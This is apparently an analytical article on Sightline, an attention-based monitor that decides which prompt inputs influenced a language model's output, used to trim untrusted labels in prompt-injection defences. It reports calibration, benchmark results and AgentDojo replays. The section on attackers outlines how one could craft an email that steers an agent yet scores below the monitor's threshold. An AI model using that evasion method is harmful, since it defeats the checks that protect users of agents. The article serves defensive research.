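In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% in small language models. Two models showed no significant improvement, a third improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, and a fourth seemed to get worse, though that result came from only two runs. They confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the results at longer distances are harder to interpret.

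One possible correction, from *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), is to multiply each attention weight by the size of the vector it transfers. This would discount the start marker in Gemma, but it didn't improve Sightline's accuracy on Qwen3-8B. It cannot detect heads that cancel each other, as in this example adapted from one of Xu and colleagues' proofs:

| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
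| Attention in head 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Attention in head 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Effect on output (head 1 minus 0.6 × head 2) | 0 | 0.4 |

Both heads give passage A more attention than passage B, but only B affects the output. Any score that never falls as attention rises must rank A at least as high as B. A classifier that gets such cases right must count attention from some heads as evidence against use.

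### Little attention on a decisive input

Faint attention can be just as misleading, because an input that gets almost no attention can still determine the action. Suppose a prompt contains a fraud flag *u*, which is −1 for "no" and 1 for "yes". An attention head divides its attention between the flag and a neutral token, giving the flag a share of 1/(1 + e^(−20*u*)). Attention to the neutral token makes the model output "pay", and attention to the flag makes it output "refuse".

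In the recorded call, the flag is −1, so it gets about two billionths of the attention and the model outputs "pay". If the flag had been 1, it would have received nearly all the attention and the model would have refused. The flag therefore decides the payment, even though it received almost no attention in the recorded call. The theorem still holds, because going from −1 to 1 is not a small change. Xu and colleagues compare this case to the skipped branch that Denning described in 1976.

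No such case appeared among the 11,746 used inputs examined on Qwen3-8B. Each input received a reading mass of 0.01 or more from at least 11 heads, and the median input did from over 1,000. However, these inputs had ordinary values, and none had been written to avoid attention.

### Layers that carry information without attention

Some newer models replace many of their attention layers with state-space layers, which keep a running summary of the text. Each token adds to the summary and multiplies every earlier contribution by e^(−*F*), where *F* depends on the token. If *F* is 3, each earlier contribution shrinks to about 5% of its previous size.

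A token can therefore change the output by erasing what came before it, even if later positions take nothing from the token itself. To first order, this can't happen in an attention head, because an input can reduce the attention weight on other text only in proportion to its own weight.

Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, one of the tested models, has 42 layers, of which 21 are state-space layers and only 4 are attention layers. Sightline uses those 4, and the theorem bounds only what passes through them, so an input with no attention route could still affect the output through the other layers.

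### Learning which attention indicates use

For every head and input, Sightline computes three numbers: the average reading mass over the output positions, the highest reading mass at any one of them, and the average as a share of the head's attention on the whole prompt. The highest value matters for short decisions, which may depend on an input at a single position. The share excludes the first token, which attracts attention regardless of the text's content.

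On Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers for each input. Sightline takes their logarithms, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results, a method called logistic regression. The weights can be negative. In one of the paper's examples, a user's query decided the output and scored +5.7. A delimiter between parts of the prompt got attention but had no visible effect, and it scored −6.7.

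Averaging attention heads within each layer, instead of keeping them separate, reduced Sightline's accuracy by 6.6 to 13.7 points. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) had already reported that averages over heads are unreliable. Its method, AT2, learns a weight for each head from the effects of removing text, whereas Sightline learns from judgements of visible use. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor for prompt injection, averages attention over heads and layers. It compensates for noise by keeping the text around the most attended tokens, because parts of a malicious instruction may get little attention.

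### Why the threshold is the tenth-smallest score

A classifier's score doesn't say how many used inputs a given threshold will miss. Sightline sets its threshold with split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples kept apart from the training data:

1. Group the labelled call sites into families, each consisting of a code repository and its copies. Call sites in a family often share a template, so the classifier tends to miss their inputs together.
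2. From each family, draw a random call site with at least one used input, and then draw one of its used inputs.
3. Sort the scores of these inputs. With *n* families and a permitted miss rate α, round α(*n* + 1) down to a whole number *k*, and use the *k*-th smallest score as the threshold.
4. In new calls, drop the label of any input that scores below the threshold.

With 1,000 families and a permitted miss rate of 1%, α(*n* + 1) is 10.01, so the threshold is the tenth-smallest score. We then score a used input from one more family. If this family is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the 1,001 families was equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001. The input is missed only if its score is below the threshold, which puts it among the ten lowest. The probability of a miss is therefore at most 10/1,001, just under 1%.

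This argument works for any score, even a useless one, which would drop few unused inputs. It also averages over the choice of the 1,000 families, so the true miss rate for a particular set can be higher. By the standard formula, it exceeds 1.4% for about one set in ten. An operator who wants at most a 10% chance of exceeding 1% would have to use the sixth-smallest score.

### Results on unseen programs

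Xu and colleagues trained the classifier on an older collection of call sites and tested it on 2,842 call sites from 2,103 other repository families. Four small open models each answered the prompts, which contained 4,918 inputs, and left 12–14% of the inputs unused.

The accuracy measure, Macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for finding used inputs and for finding unused ones. Conservative merge finds every used input but no unused ones, so it scores about 47%. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of unused inputs whose labels each method dropped when calibrated to miss about 1% of used inputs. The best rival is whichever of seven other methods did best for that model and measure.

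| Model | Macro-F1, Sightline | Macro-F1, best rival | Labels dropped, Sightline | Labels dropped, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 29.4 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 84.1 | 79.6 | 58.5 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 86.7 | 80.5 | 61.6 | 37.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 81.1 | 79.1 | 43.9 | 26.8 |

On Nemotron, the difference in Macro-F1 could be due to chance. The advantage in dropped labels remained when Xu and colleagues calibrated Sightline on about 150 families from the older collection. It still dropped 43.8–60.1% of labels, and 33.7–58.0% with the stricter threshold for a particular calibration set. Sightline also did well on confident outputs and on prompts with duplicated content.

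In a separate test, the researchers put a unique name, word, number or web address into each prompt. The value appeared word for word in 476 outputs, which proves that the model used it, without anyone having to judge. Sightline reported all 476 cases. They all involved copying, so the test doesn't cover subtler kinds of use.

The percentages of dropped labels count only unused inputs, which are a small share of the total. If 12% of inputs are unused and Sightline drops 43.9% of those, it removes 5.3% of all labels. With 14% unused and 65.6% dropped, it removes 9.2%. For every 1,000 labels that conservative merge attaches at ordinary call sites, Sightline would therefore correctly remove between 53 and 92. It would also wrongly remove about 9 if the 1% miss rate applied evenly to all used inputs, so between one in eleven and one in seven of the removed labels would be a mistake.

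Mistakes also add up when one call feeds the next. If an input's influence passes through five calls, each with an independent 1% chance of a miss, the chance of losing its label somewhere is about 5%.

Sightline is fast enough to run on every call. It took a median of 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call on one graphics processor, whereas asking a commercial model to judge a single input took about 13 seconds and cost four cents. Recording attention while Qwen3-8B wrote its answer made generation about 2% slower.

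### What counted as a miss

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 labelled which inputs each output had visibly used, following a procedure like PRISM's. Their labels agreed well (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), and about as well when two of the researchers also labelled a sample.

The 1% limit therefore applies only to uses that these models could detect. In the study of leaked PINs, a secret in the system prompt changed lists of random numbers without appearing in them. Sightline's standard would count that secret as unused and dropping its label as a success. It also counts an input that caused a refusal as unused, as PRISM's labels do.

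As in the PRISM study, a language model invented the input values, because running thousands of applications would have required their accounts, services and users. Three of the researchers checked 100 of these values and agreed that 95 were plausible. When other models invented new values and the researchers relabelled the new outputs, the verdict changed for 2–4% of inputs. That is more than the 1% of misses that the calibration allows, so a programmer should recalibrate on data recorded from the actual application before relying on that limit.

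### Reading a closed model's calls with an open one

Like CausalArmor and GIF, Sightline can use an open model in place of a closed one. It runs the open model on the recorded prompt and output, then uses that model's attention. Xu and colleagues tested this by treating each of their four models in turn as closed.

With Qwen3-8B as the reader, Macro-F1 was 84.9 on Granite's calls, 85.3 on Gemma's and 83.2 on Nemotron's. Those models scored 84.1, 86.7 and 81.1 when reading their own calls. Across all twelve pairs, using another model as the reader changed the score by −4.2 to +3.2 points, averaging −0.4. Looking for text shared by the input and output scored 14 to 15 points lower than Qwen3-8B.

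This is useful to an auditor, but the scores come from the open model, so the theorem describes a computation that didn't produce the output. The substitute still works because visible use is a relation between two texts, which a second model's attention can pick up. It would be less likely to reveal an influence specific to the closed model, such as a habit from its training. All four models were small, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on outputs from the largest commercial models.

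### Replaying attacked agents

The benefits should be greater in agents, whose prompts contain many tool results. Xu and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs in which Qwen3-8B was the agent and attackers had planted instructions. They compared the methods on 517 input-call pairs from 120 turns with tool calls. For this test, they allowed a 5% miss rate and calibrated on whole runs instead of repository families.

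Sightline removed 50.0% of the labels that conservative merge had attached from unused inputs, with a miss rate of 3.9%. AttnTrace, another attention-based method, removed 38.3%, and the other six methods each removed at most 15.7%. With Sightline's labels, a policy like that of FIDES, which blocks any consequential call with an untrusted label, still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack, whether all tool results counted as untrusted or only those with injected text.

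None of the 34 attack calls got through, but the sample is small. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 8.4%, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 34 independent attempts. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts at that rate would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

The replay also measured labels rather than finished work. One remaining label can block a call, as in the courier example.

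The attacks were not written to get past Sightline. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns about such tests, because it is easy to build a defence against any particular attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found that attacks adapted to a defence often had much higher success rates than the fixed ones, although some defences that restrict an agent's actions remained effective.

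### An average that an attacker can depart from

The 1% limit applies to a used input drawn at random from programs like those in the calibration data, but an attacker can choose which input to send. An attacker who finds one email that influences the agent and scores below the threshold can send it to every company using the same tool, and Sightline may then miss it nearly every time.

Searching for such an email seems feasible, though Xu and colleagues did not test it. The attacker could run the same open model and classifier privately and try many wordings. Attention from some heads counts as evidence against use, so the attacker could look for text that attracts attention from those heads while still steering the action.

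Other uses of conformal prediction have the same problem. According to *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025), the guarantee "easily breaks" when someone manipulates the test data. Robust versions exist, but they cover only changes up to a fixed size, such as small adjustments to the pixels of an image, and an attacker who writes an email has no such limit. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) found that calibrating on attacked data can keep the error rate near its target over a range of attack strengths, but the operator has to anticipate the kind of attack.

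*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a threshold chosen on one kind of attack can fail on another. Its system scored each argument of a tool call by its similarity to untrusted text and allowed those below a threshold. The threshold was chosen on attacks whose text appeared word for word in the call, then tested on attacks without that overlap. The share of recipients, accounts and similar arguments that an attacker had changed and the system allowed rose to 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%. Recalibrating on the new attacks reduced the average to 0.04%, but the score was almost useless on those attacks, so the system also altered or blocked 84% of the harmless arguments.

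Rahman and colleagues also show how an average can hide failures even when the attacks don't change. In their data, about 12% of arguments specified a target, such as a payment account. If a system guarantees only that at most 1% of all arguments are both corrupted and allowed, all of those failures could be in targets, so about 8% of targets could be wrong.

Sightline's misses are uneven too. In an analysis that allowed 5% misses overall on Qwen3-8B, it missed 10.1% of used inputs in the fifth of outputs the model was most confident about. That group probably includes short decisions and copied account numbers. Xu and colleagues corrected this by calibrating each fifth separately, which kept the miss rate below 1% in all of them while still dropping 42.5–61.0% of the spurious labels. An operator could do the same for payments or passwords, given enough labelled examples. A 1% limit requires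 at least 99 families for each group, because with fewer, *k* is zero and Sightline drops nothing.

Separate calibration still doesn't protect against an attacker who has studied the classifier. When Sightline misses such an attack, it removes the untrusted label but leaves the action that the attacker caused. An operator could reduce this risk by having the model choose the action again without the inputs that Sightline dropped, as Siddiqui and colleagues do after their search.
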